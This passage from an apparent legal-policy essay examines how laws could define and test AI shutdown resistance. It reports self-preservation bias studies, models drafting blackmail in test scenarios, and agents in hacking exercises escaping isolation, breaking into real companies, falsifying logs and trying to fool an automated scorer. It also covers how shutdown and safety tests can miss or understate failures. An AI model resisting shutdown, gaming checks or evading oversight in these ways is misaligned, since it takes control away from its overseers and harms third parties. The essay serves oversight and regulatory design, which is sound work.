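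This rule covers both too much and too little. It would make a company liable when a flood destroys the control panel. Like Article 14 of the EU AI Act, it would also miss failed attempts to resist shutdown.

Drafters can fix the first fault by adding a defence. Ayres and Balkin mention a bill on financial AI, introduced in December 2023, that would impose strict liability for breaches of securities law unless the person took "reasonable steps" to prevent them. For failed attempts, the rule could depend on what the blocked command would have done if it had run. An inspector can determine that from the command itself, but not whether the agent was clearing out old files or trying to stay on. Strict liability is therefore a reasonable basis for fines and repair orders, but a poor one for prison sentences or for claims about how a model tends to behave.

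### A paired test

Based on Ward and colleagues' idea, testers might be able to tell the cleaning agent from the resisting one by keeping the task the same and changing only whether the act prevents the shutdown.

In an invented example, an agent is halfway through labelling 300 photographs when it reads a notice that the machine will shut down in five minutes. The folder contains a settings file, and the agent has read a note explaining what the file does. In one version of the test, the shutdown program needs the file, so deleting it stops the shutdown. In the other, the program has its own copy, so deleting the file does not affect the shutdown. The testers run 500 trials of each version. The agent deletes the file in 200 trials (40 per cent) when that stops the shutdown, and in 10 (2 per cent) when it does not.

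A model that deleted the file to tidy up would do so about equally often in both versions. The gap of 38 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance, and it shows that the deletions depend on their effect on the shutdown. If background causes such as tidiness lead to deletion in 2 per cent of trials in both versions, they explain only one in twenty of the deletions in the first version.

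The note about the file has to differ between the versions, and its wording could affect the model in other ways, as the extra sentence about explosives affected GPT-4. The testers should therefore repeat the test with the note phrased differently. They should also add a version in which the shutdown has been cancelled, because Ward and colleagues' definition requires a guarantee that the machine will stay on. If the model rarely deletes the file in that version too, the case that it deletes the file in order to stay on is much stronger.

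Even so, these results can't separate self-preservation from a drive to finish the task. In both original versions, a shutdown would end the model's operation and leave photographs unlabelled, so both explanations predict a high rate when deletion works and a low rate when it doesn't. The testers would have to separate survival from the work:

| Version | If the model acts to stay on | If it acts to finish the task | If it is tidying up |
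|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion stops the shutdown, work unfinished | High | High | Low |
| Deletion has no effect, work unfinished | Low | Low | Low |
| Deletion stops the shutdown, work finished | High | Low | Low |
| Deletion stops the shutdown, another system will finish the work | High | Low | Low |

Google DeepMind's trials with a shutdown after the task resemble the third row. The models complied in all of them, which favours the task explanation for those models. A high rate of resistance in that row would still leave some doubt, because a model might try to stay on in case more work arrived.

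Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, ran a paired test on 23 models. Each model saw the scores of the current AI system and a proposed replacement that was better on average, then recommended either keeping the current system or switching. It judged the same scores twice, once in the role of the current system and once in the role of the replacement. The researchers counted how often it recommended keeping the current system in the first role and switching in the second.

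Most models did so in more than 40 per cent of 1,000 scenarios. The rate was 61.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the models judged the same scores in the role of an outsider, their verdicts were closer to those they gave as the replacement than to those they gave as the old system. This suggests that the bias came mainly from the old system resisting replacement.

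But a model might also favour its own side because it is playing its assigned role, as an advocate would. When the researchers told one model to accept replacement, its rate fell from 76.6 to 32.1 per cent. A low rate can mislead too, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by systems with worse scores. Migliarini and colleagues accept that their measure does not capture "underlying motivations". *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which tests a small model's choice between KEEP and STOP in shutdown scenarios, also does not treat a preference for KEEP as proof of a motive.

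### What a model writes about its reasons

Reading the model's reasoning may seem a simpler way to establish intent. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and some of it looks like a confession. Salib quotes GPT-4.5's reference to the "imminent threat of termination to my existence," written shortly before it drafted a blackmail email. He argues that if a human blackmailer had written that, any court would call it intent.

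Some researchers use written reasoning in much this way. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) prompted models to write both a "superficial thought" and an "inner thought". An AI judge then decided from the text whether self-preservation drove the model's decision. But the model wrote both passages because the prompt asked for them, so calling the second one "inner" doesn't make it any more private or sincere.

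In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such statements affect what a model does. From each of four models, they collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail in the blackmail scenario. They then removed individual sentences, had the model continue from that point 100 times, and compared the outcomes. If the same idea reappeared later, they removed it again.

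Statements about self-preservation, such as one that the model's survival came before other ethical considerations, were the easiest to remove and had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation statements were closer to after-the-fact rationalisations than to causes.

The threat of replacement can still influence a model even if the sentence about survival does not. Salib points out that in Anthropic's control trials, where nobody threatened to replace the models, none of them resorted to blackmail. The two results come from partly different models, but together they suggest that a court would learn more by testing a model without the threat than by reading what the model wrote about it.

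Other research gives similar reasons for caution. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that a model can produce plausible legal reasoning that hides a bias from its training. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be accurate when a model needs it to do the task, though a model may also keep writing long after it has settled on an answer.

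A court could therefore give some of a model's statements more weight than others. "The script in this folder will shut me down, so I'll replace line 3" shows what the model had noticed and what it was about to do, and the court can check both against the log. "I must survive" and "I was only tidying up" are both weak evidence of purpose. Motives can also be hard to separate. Salib reports that in one trial Claude Opus 4 called self-preservation critical because after a wipe "I lose all ability to advance my mandate". That sentence supports both the survival explanation and the task explanation.

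Examining a model's internal activity doesn't yet solve the problem of identifying its motive. Karvonen and colleagues gave AI investigators three tools for reading that activity. The tools had helped in earlier tests on models with deliberately implanted quirks, but in this study they did not improve predictions of how a change to the prompt would affect behaviour. An expert witness who relied on such a tool to identify a model's motive should expect hard questions about that result.

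### Whether the motive should matter

Suppose two AI agents check doses at different hospital pharmacies, and both disable their shutdown scripts after engineers find a fault. One does it to keep itself running, and the other to finish the day's prescriptions. Both put patients in the same danger and deprive the engineers of the same control, so it would be odd to find that only one violated the ban.

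The best reason to consider an agent's motive is that it helps predict what the agent will do next. If an agent resists only to finish its work, a clear instruction that shutdown comes first may be enough to stop the resistance. An agent that also resists when it has no work left may need retraining or withdrawal. Resistance for the sake of a task is still a concern, since on Omohundro's account nearly any task could produce it. A regulator should consider motive when choosing a remedy, but leave it out of the definition of the violation.

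For the violation itself, knowledge is a better requirement than purpose. The definition proposed earlier already requires an order or notice. It could also require that, before acting, the agent had information showing that its action would obstruct the shutdown. This would exclude an agent that accidentally deletes an unfamiliar file, but include one that deletes the file to save space, knowing this will obstruct the shutdown. Ashton notes that a court can often establish oblique intent without identifying the actor's ultimate aim, so nobody would have to decide whether the pharmacy agent was protecting itself or its prescriptions.

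A separate rule should cover the people and companies responsible. A company could have to pay a fine or repair the model even without proof that its developers intended the resistance, unless it had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Before sending anyone to prison, a court should require proof of that person's own state of mind, such as evidence that they had seen test results showing the resistance and released the model anyway.

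## Capability, tendency or a single event

A ban could apply to an AI system because it can resist shutdown, because it often does, or because it did so once, and each of these grounds requires different evidence. The press release from Sanders' office describes a capability, the laboratory trials measured tendencies, and the invoice agent's case concerns a single event.

| Target of the rule | What would prove it | What would disprove it |
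|---|---|---|
| Capability to resist | One trial in which the system defeats a specified shutdown mechanism after testers tell it to try | Nothing completely, though repeated failures under skilled testers make the capability less likely |
| Tendency to resist | Resistance in more than the permitted share of trials, under stated conditions | A rate reliably below the limit, under the same conditions |
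| An act of resistance | Records of a valid order or notice, and of conduct that then obstructed the shutdown | Records showing that no order or notice reached the system, or that something else caused the delay |

Suppose a model disables its shutdown script in one trial out of 1,000. It has the capability to resist shutdown, but its tendency to do so is weak, and a regulator might accept the model. But if customers shut it down 10,000 times a year, they can expect it to resist about ten times.

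### A ban on what a system could do

MeriTalk describes the Sanders and Casar bill as prohibiting systems with "the ability to subvert shutdown commands". Almost any agent with permission to edit its shutdown script has that ability, so the ban, read literally, would cover most agents that companies find useful.

A company could respond by moving the script to a folder that the agent can't edit. The agent would then be legal, though the model hadn't changed. The same model would still be illegal at a company where it could edit the script. A literal ban therefore regulates the combination of model, permissions and shutdown mechanism, and a developer who supplies only the model can't know whether it complies.

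File permissions also give less protection than they once did. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke into it without human help in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

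The test did not involve a shutdown mechanism, and the conditions favoured the models. According to Thesis9, the safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, a system that can take over a company's network could probably also reach a shutdown server on that network.

A legislature would also have to say whether "ability" refers to the bare model or to the product customers receive. OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking. That figure covers only requests from users, so it doesn't show what an agent will do on its own initiative when a shutdown would stop it finishing a task.

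### A threshold against a stronger mechanism

Supporters of a capability rule have a good answer to the objection that it covers too much. Testers could tell the system to defeat a strong shutdown mechanism, which could run on a separate machine with its own credentials, accept only signed orders, and cut off the agent's power and network access. An agent that can only edit files in its own folder would fail to defeat it, and so remain legal.

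OpenAI already defines a limit for hacking in this way. A model can reach the "Critical" level in its safety framework by being able to carry out new kinds of attack "against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal". Testers can also grade the targets. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. A law could set its limit at the elite level, but Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so human labels are an unreliable guide to what is difficult for a model. A regulator would do better to specify the mechanism.

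The set of models that any such threshold covers will change over time. If the law fixes the mechanism permanently, more models will be able to defeat it each year, and the ban will again cover ordinary products. If an agency keeps strengthening the mechanism, a model that is illegal one year could become legal the next. That makes some sense, because the danger depends on how the model compares with whatever is supposed to stop it.

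A failed attempt is also weak evidence that a system is safe, because testing one agent alone can miss what the same model can do with help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to break into the institute's network, but agents running on it took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that one of them ran code on a Hugging Face production server by reproducing a technique that another agent had already used.

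### "Can easily be modified"

Sanders and Casar's summary defines superintelligence to include a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level performance. The phrase does not apply to subverting shutdown commands, which the summary lists separately. A drafter might want to extend it to cover that behavior, because a developer could otherwise sell a model that complies with shutdown commands but that a customer could easily modify to subvert them.

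A programmer can turn a text-only model into an agent without further training, just by adding software around it. They can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning could teach a model to ignore shutdown orders or make it less likely to refuse to hack.

Unlike a company that hosts its own model, a company that publishes the weights can't control who fine-tunes it, because anyone can train a copy on their own machines. On a broad reading, the phrase would therefore ban nearly every open-weight model that can work as an agent, no matter how reliably the original version shuts down. If a legislature wants that result, it should say so openly.

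Otherwise, the rule should define "easily" by a budget. The test could be, for example, whether a skilled team with $10,000, one week and public data could make the system defeat the specified mechanism. If testers tried and failed, the developer would have some evidence in its defence.

### Why a tendency needs stated conditions

No model has a single rate of resistance, because the rate changes with the prompt, the tools and the timing. Anthropic measured a similar effect when it reran part of a record in which Claude Mythos 5 was attacking systems outside its exercise. It inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the message, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90 per cent of reruns when the message was the last thing it read, in 55 per cent when one of its own turns followed the message, and in 40 per cent when three did.

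The message limited the task and did not order a shutdown. Still, the model and the wording were the same in each version, and whether the model usually obeyed depended on how recently it had received the message.

Now suppose a law allows resistance in no more than 1 per cent of trials but does not specify the conditions. An invented model resists 0.1 per cent of orders that it has only just read and 6 per cent of orders that are three turns old. If the company tests nine fresh orders for every older one, it reports a rate of

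0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.69 per cent,

and the model passes. If the regulator tests equal numbers, it finds 3.05 per cent, and the model fails. Both have done the sums correctly.

The law, or the rules made under it, must therefore specify the version of the system, the prompt, the tools and permissions, the shutdown mechanism, the wording and timing of the order, and the mix of scenarios. A system whose rate falls below the limit has passed only under those conditions. In Anthropic's reruns, the newer Claude Opus 5 generally behaved better than the models that had caused the incidents. But in one of the three records it held back less often than the original model, which a regulator who tested only the other two would have missed.

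### The break-in at Hugging Face

Lawmakers have cited the break-in at Hugging Face as proof that companies are losing control of AI. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, which evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research wrote it.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. According to its creators, perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises cannot be solved in the prescribed way. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used the store this way, and about 700 joined the attack.

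METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents thought the scorer would check their records for signs of cheating. It did not, and they could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they had already worked out.

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why, but thinks an unexpected outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. One agent got an error message, guessed that the service was overloaded, and decided to wait.

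According to OpenAI's technical report, staff on call advised on June 27 that there was no need to stop the run, after a monitoring tool had flagged earlier activity by agents in the same set of exercises. OpenAI did not stop the exercises until July 20. It reported that all work with the main model's family had been shut down by July 23, but then found one more version still running and shut it down on July 29.

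The break-in is strong evidence that agents can escape isolation, hack a real company and falsify records, but it is not evidence of shutdown resistance. Neither account describes an agent defying a shutdown instruction. The mass stop on July 12 seems to have come without notice. OpenAI's timeline mentions no resistance to the later shutdowns, although METR did not examine the period after July 13.

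The agents left things behind that could make a shutdown incomplete. OpenAI reports that one agent put a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds, and that staff later removed 22 administrator accounts its models had created. Stopping the agents would not have removed the script or the accounts. But the agents seem to have made them to get further with their exercises, and neither report links them to an expected shutdown.

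An investigator who searched the message board for "STOP" could also mistake the messages for shutdown orders. The agents used the word among themselves to manage shared work, and none of them had authority to order a shutdown.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had also entered real companies' systems. In August the company found a fourth case in records that its first search had missed. In all four, the instructions for a hacking exercise said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

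| Model | What it did | How the activity ended | Shutdown instruction to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out | None described |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | The company's system stopped responding | None described |
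| An internal research model | Broke into outside systems while looking for its practice target, which had gone offline | The model recognised a real company and stopped attacking it | None described; the exercise shut down the target machine, not the model |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after accidentally cutting off its own target | The model used up its text budget | None described; the model itself tried to end the task |

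In the case of the internal research model, nobody had told the model to stop. The machine that shut down was the practice target, which the exercise ran for only 24 hours. Because the model carried on working after that shutdown, a log of the case would be easy to misread as shutdown resistance.

The early version of Opus 4.6 did nearly the opposite of resisting shutdown. After it had cut off its target, it used a command to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it from quitting. It tried seven more times. These attempts do not excuse what it did next, but they suggest a simple safety measure that a ban on resistance would not require, which is to let models end a task without penalty. When Anthropic reran the internal research model's case with this option, the model quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target had gone.

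### What an investigator would need

Had OpenAI's software recorded who or what ended each agent's run, METR could have explained the mass stop on July 12. An investigator looking into suspected shutdown resistance would need that record and several others:

- the order or notice, and the time at which each agent read it;
- everything the model read, wrote and ran, including any summary that replaced older text when its memory filled up;
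- a copy of these logs on a machine that the agents could not reach;
- a snapshot of the files, permissions and running processes;
- the exact weights, settings and software.

The summaries can change what a model says it believes. Late in the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic repeatedly paused the record and asked the model whether its actions might affect the real world. The model said they might in almost none of its answers before one such summary, and in about 40 per cent after it.

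METR had about 1,300 records of agents at work, but most were missing some of the agent's activity, often because its workspace had reset. In at least 96, agents had falsified the record to show a different command from the one that ran. The cases investigators found were all small tests, but better forgeries would have been harder to spot. The times of individual actions were estimates. The three investigators had far too much to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse the records.

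The investigators also couldn't query the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Securing a dangerous model this way is sensible, but the law should let investigators run it under supervision. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, the House bill would make companies under an emergency order preserve weights and operating data. But a company may have deleted some of these before an order is issued, and there may never be an order if the episode counts as structured testing.

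A replay can fill some of the gaps. Researchers load the record up to a chosen moment, let the same model continue from there many times, and change one detail to see what difference it makes. Anthropic did this at the point where the internal research model had recognised a real company and backed off. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of the replays, so its restraint in the original run may have been due to chance.

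How long the model might otherwise have continued depends on whether its decisions to stop are independent. If each block of ten actions gives a separate 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 100 actions is 1 − 0.945<sup>10</sup>, or about 43 per cent. But Anthropic points out that the decisions may be linked, in which case the model could carry on indefinitely.

An investigator could use the same method to add a valid shutdown order and count how often the model obeys. The count would be evidence of a tendency rather than of what the model did in the original event, because nobody gave the order then.

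Replays leave out much of the original event. In Anthropic's longer replays, a Claude model invented the outside systems' responses. A replay also begins with a record that may already be full of misconduct, which the model may simply continue. Recreating the Hugging Face attack would require hundreds of agents reacting to one another. Another problem is that a model in a replay may correctly conclude that it is in a simulation. When Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, its newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated.

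A replay cannot establish what happened. Even if a model disables its shutdown script in 300 of 1,000 replays, a court needs the original records to determine whether it did so on the afternoon in question.

### The errors each rule would make

Suppose companies sell 1,000 different AI agents. Of these, 900 could disable an ordinary shutdown script, and 20 of the 900 do so often enough to be dangerous. A literal capability ban would remove all 20, along with 880 harmless ones. A tendency test that detects 80 per cent of the dangerous agents and wrongly fails 2 per cent of the others would catch 16, miss 4, and fail about 20 harmless ones. A rule about events would not affect the harmless agents, but it would apply to a dangerous one only after that agent had resisted a shutdown.

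These numbers are invented, and a higher threshold or a better test would improve them. The four agents that the tendency test misses may resist only in conditions that the testers never tried.

The Hugging Face case shows how late an event rule can take effect. The intrusion ended on July 13, but OpenAI did not link it to its own agents until July 20. OpenAI accepts that some earlier signals could have led to a faster response. The warning in June would not have triggered a rule that required serious harm, so an event rule should also cover blocked attempts and near misses.

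*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a scale that would help with this. The scale starts with behaviour seen only in research, moves up through isolated and then repeated incidents in real use, and ends with a breakdown of control. A legislature could require more testing at the lower levels and allow shutdown orders at the higher ones. The legislature would need to say where accidents like those in July belong on the scale, since they began in tests but harmed real companies.

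The right target depends on how much damage a first failure could do. A rule about events may be enough for an invoice agent whose mistakes an accountant can reverse. A system that can take over a well-defended network might destroy both the shutdown mechanism and the evidence of its first act of resistance. For such a system, capability alone should justify requiring a stronger shutdown mechanism and regular tests of its tendency to resist, even if it does not justify a ban.

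## How to design a test that a regulator could use

Suppose a law allows a company to sell an accounting agent only if the agent resists no more than 1 per cent of shutdown orders. To enforce it, a regulator needs a written procedure that a second laboratory could repeat with roughly the same result. The closest published method is that of Biyani and colleagues, and several of the steps below borrow from it.

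### The protocol

1. Fix the system. The regulator needs the exact model weights, or the provider's written promise to keep one version available unchanged. It also needs the system prompt, tools, permissions, safeguards and settings that customers get. Settings are easy to lose track of. Biyani and colleagues reached all seven of their models through an intermediary service, and they warn that requesting the same settings doesn't establish that every provider applied them. That does little harm in a research paper, but a company facing a ban can fairly ask exactly which system failed.

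2. Choose scenarios that represent real use. The best source is the product's own logs. Testers could draw several hundred recent jobs at random, remove the personal data, and insert a shutdown order into a replay of each. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how far invented tests can drift from real use. Prompts from two standard safety benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real queries to chatbots. A clean result on one kind of input puts no limit on the failure rate for another kind, unless there is some reason to think that the model treats them alike. The scenarios also need a shutdown script stored where the real product keeps it. Without one, the test can show whether the agent ignores orders but not whether it tampers.

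3. Vary the order. Testers should use several wordings, deliver the order at several stages of the job, and put any standing instruction about shutdown sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message, since Schlatter and colleagues found that the placement matters. Four wordings, two placements and five stages make 40 combinations, which testers can assign to scenarios at random. Stages need some care. Biyani and colleagues placed their orders by position in the recording, and they point out that halfway through the messages may not be halfway through the work. A regulator could define stages by events instead, such as "after the agent opens the payment form and before it submits it".

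4. Check that the model understood. Asking the agent during the trial would change the trial. Testers can save the state of the run at the moment the order arrives, load it again separately, and ask that copy what the message requires and by when. They should put the same question to a few people who use such software. If the people find the wording unclear, the testers should drop it for every model. If the people understand and the model doesn't, the trial still counts. The testers should record these cases separately, since they call for a different repair.

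5. Run the controls. A baseline with no shutdown shows how often the agent edits the script or overruns for unrelated reasons. It is a simpler relative of the paired test of purpose. Testers should also run a trivial program that stops whenever anyone tells it to. If that program fails, the fault is in the test, as when Anthropic's software kept a model running after it had tried to quit. Finally, Kaur calls for a positive control, meaning a model that is known to misbehave. Suppose testers train a copy of the agent to resist and the test detects 80 of 100 acts of resistance. The test misses a fifth, so a measured rate of 1 per cent suggests a true rate of 1.25 per cent. This correction assumes that natural resistance is as easy to detect as the trained kind.

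6. Score the system records before reading the transcripts. A program can check whether the agent's processes ended on time, whether the shutdown script still matches the approved copy, and which scheduled jobs and accounts are new. The testers should lock those scores before anyone reads what the model wrote. A reader who has seen "I must survive" may call a slow exit resistance, and a reader who has seen a polite apology may forgive one. Biyani and colleagues kept the two apart by using fixed rules to classify each response and a separate AI model to label the stated reasons, which could not alter the classification. False reports and threats may leave no mark on the file system, so people have to read for those, preferably without knowing whose model it is.

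7. Publish the pass mark, the number of trials, the scoring rules and the permitted reasons for discarding a trial before the first trial runs. The scenarios themselves can stay secret. A model that resists 1 per cent of orders has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If its developer may take the test ten times and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 40 per cent.

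The scoring rules also have to specify in advance how to count odd cases, such as gibberish. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) scored models under three definitions of failure, and only the broadest counted gibberish. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1 per cent of its answers. Gemma produced almost none, but it failed to refuse requests much more often than GPT-OSS did, in 14.14 per cent of cases. Someone who chose the definition after seeing such figures could strongly influence which model scored better.

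### What a clean result proves

Suppose the agent stops in every one of n trials. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

According to Kaur, a bound of 1 per cent requires exactly 299 clean trials, and a bound of 0.1 per cent requires 2,995. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds back to 1934.

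The last column shows what each bound would mean for a system that its operators shut down 10,000 times a day.

| Clean independent trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

An agent could pass all 300 trials and still resist shutdown 36,500 times a year. Many of those cases might amount to one extra invoice before somebody closes the program, but we can't tell from the bound alone how many would be worse. To lower the bound to one failure a year, testers would need about 11 million clean trials.

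Lawyers are likely to misread the 95 per cent. It means that an agent at the limit would pass only 5 per cent of the time, not that an agent that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being below the limit. Suppose companies submit 1,000 agents, of which 900 resist 1 per cent of shutdown orders and 100 never resist. After 300 trials each, all 100 agents that never resist would pass, and so would about 44 of the others. Nearly a third of the agents that passed would then be ones the test was supposed to catch.

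A regulator that doesn't want to fail an agent over a single lapse can allow one failure and keep the bound at 1 per cent by running 473 trials instead of 299, or allow two and run 628. It has to choose the number of trials beforehand, because adding trials until the agent passes is like taking the best of ten attempts.

Testers may be able to learn about rare failures without running millions of trials. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce the bad output, even when the likelihood is tiny, and uses those estimates to forecast how likely the worst query in a much larger set is to produce it. Testers could try this with shutdown orders. The forecast only works if the real orders come from the same mix as the tested ones, which makes step 2 even more important.

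Published results often omit the information needed to calculate a bound. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines how developers report zero or near-zero results and notes that "0%" without a denominator or a rounding rule does not establish that there were no failures. A company that rounds to whole percentages would report 14 failures in 3,000 trials as 0%.

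Kaur describes a subtler gap in Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, but it counted bad cases by prompt and found 4. Readers therefore can't work out how many of the 1,640 answers were bad, which matters because answers are what users receive.

### Why 3,000 trials can be worth about 98

The formula requires independent trials, and repeated trials of one scenario are not independent. If the invoice agent ignores an order because of something odd in one supplier's file, it will probably ignore the order again when the testers rerun that file. Testers learn very little from the hundredth run that they did not learn from the first ten.

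*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) shows how strong this effect can be. A small coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. It failed every attempt at 83 tasks, succeeded every time at 10, and had mixed results on only 35.

Statisticians measure the effect with the within-scenario correlation, ρ. At zero, two trials of one scenario are no more alike than trials of two different scenarios. At one, every trial of a scenario comes out the same. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, called the design effect, for m trials of each scenario:

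design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Suppose testers run 30 scenarios 100 times each and the correlation is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the 3,000 trials carry about as much information as 3,000 / 30.7, or 98, independent ones. More repeats would hardly help, because with 30 scenarios and this correlation, the equivalent number of independent trials can't rise above 100.

A correlation of 0.3 is plausible. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt. As a result, its 2,400 answers to 120 prompts carried about as much information as 407 independent answers. That study does not concern shutdown, so a regulator would itself have to measure the correlation for shutdown orders.

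The remedy is to run more scenarios and repeat each one less. Every row below has 3,000 trials and a correlation of 0.3.

| Scenarios | Trials of each | Design effect | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 30.7 | 98 trials |
| 300 | 10 | 3.7 | 811 trials |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1.6 | 1,875 trials |
| 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 3,000 trials |

Kaur warns against putting 98 into the earlier formula, which would give an upper bound of 3 per cent, because the design effect is an approximation about variance and 98 is not a real number of trials. In this example, the bound depends heavily on how failure rates vary between scenarios. If failures come from a few bad scenarios, in each of which the agent resists about 30 per cent of the time, a test with no failures does give a bound of about 3 per cent. But if failure rates range more continuously, from almost nothing in most scenarios to high in a few, the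 beta-binomial model, which Kaur recommends for such cases, gives about 1.1 per cent.

If the model never resists shutdown during the test, the results can't show which of these is right. They can't even be used to estimate the correlation, since every scenario had the same result. The regulator has to settle both beforehand, perhaps from tests of models that do resist. Either way, the bound is at least ten times the 0.1 per cent that 3,000 trials without resistance seem to imply.

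The same problem affects the best shutdown results so far. In the trials based on real developers' sessions, Biyani and colleagues saw no failures from four models in 3,000 trials each. If the trials were independent, the upper bound on each model's failure rate would be 0.1 per cent. But the trials came from only 50 sessions, and if every trial of a session would have given the same result, the bound is about 6 per cent. The right figure is somewhere between the two.

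The researchers did allow for clustering, by resampling whole tasks when they calculated their margins of error. This method is sound when there are some failures, but not when there are none, because resampling zeros produces only zeros. In the runs without signatures, Grok 4.6 never failed to stop on the software-repair tasks, so its margin of error came out as 0 to 0 per cent. A regulator who copied this method would need a separate rule for results with no failures.

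Fifty tasks is also about the fewest that a regulator should accept. *GYROval* cites advice that the usual corrections for clustered trials need around 50 clusters (here, tasks), and that using fewer tends to make results look more certain than they are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes how to calculate a margin of error that widens as the trials within a cluster become more alike. When a cluster's trials are all identical, the cluster counts as a single observation.

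Testers who adapt as they go need yet another way to count trials. If an expert spends a day looking for a way to provoke resistance, with each attempt building on the last, Kaur would count the whole day as one trial, even if it took 100 attempts. A second trial requires a different expert who starts afresh. One skilled search can still provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts if it nearly always exposes bad models and rarely makes good ones fail.

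### Average and consistent performance

Even a correct average doesn't show how the failures are spread. Suppose an agent fails 90 of 3,000 trials, or 3 per cent, across 30 scenarios. It might fail 90 times in one scenario and never in the others, or three times in every scenario. In the first case the agent has one bad fault that an engineer can probably find, but in the second it could fail anywhere.

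*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this difference on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It tested 18 models on 544 prompts, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related variants. They scored 100 per cent when one success in four tries was enough, so they were able to do the tasks.

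The size of that gap doesn't carry over to shutdown, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one model had already got wrong, so the exam concentrates on weak spots. The scoring method is still suitable, since an operator who presses a stop button needs the agent to stop that time, with that wording. If it fails, it doesn't help that the agent would have stopped on three tries out of four.

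A shutdown test should therefore report both the share of orders that the agent resisted and the share of scenarios in which it stopped every time. The second figure depends on the number of tries per scenario, so a law that uses it has to fix that number. An agent with an independent 1 per cent chance of resisting each order has a 96 per cent chance of stopping every time in four tries, but a 37 per cent chance in 100.

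### Where to set the pass mark

The strictness of a zero-failure pass mark depends entirely on the number of trials, although it looks like the strictest option and politicians would find it the easiest to defend. An agent that resists one shutdown order in 1,000 has a 74 per cent chance of a clean result in 300 independent trials, a 5 per cent chance in 3,000, and almost none in 30,000. A law that requires zero failures without fixing the number of trials sets no definite standard and gives companies a reason to run as few trials as possible.

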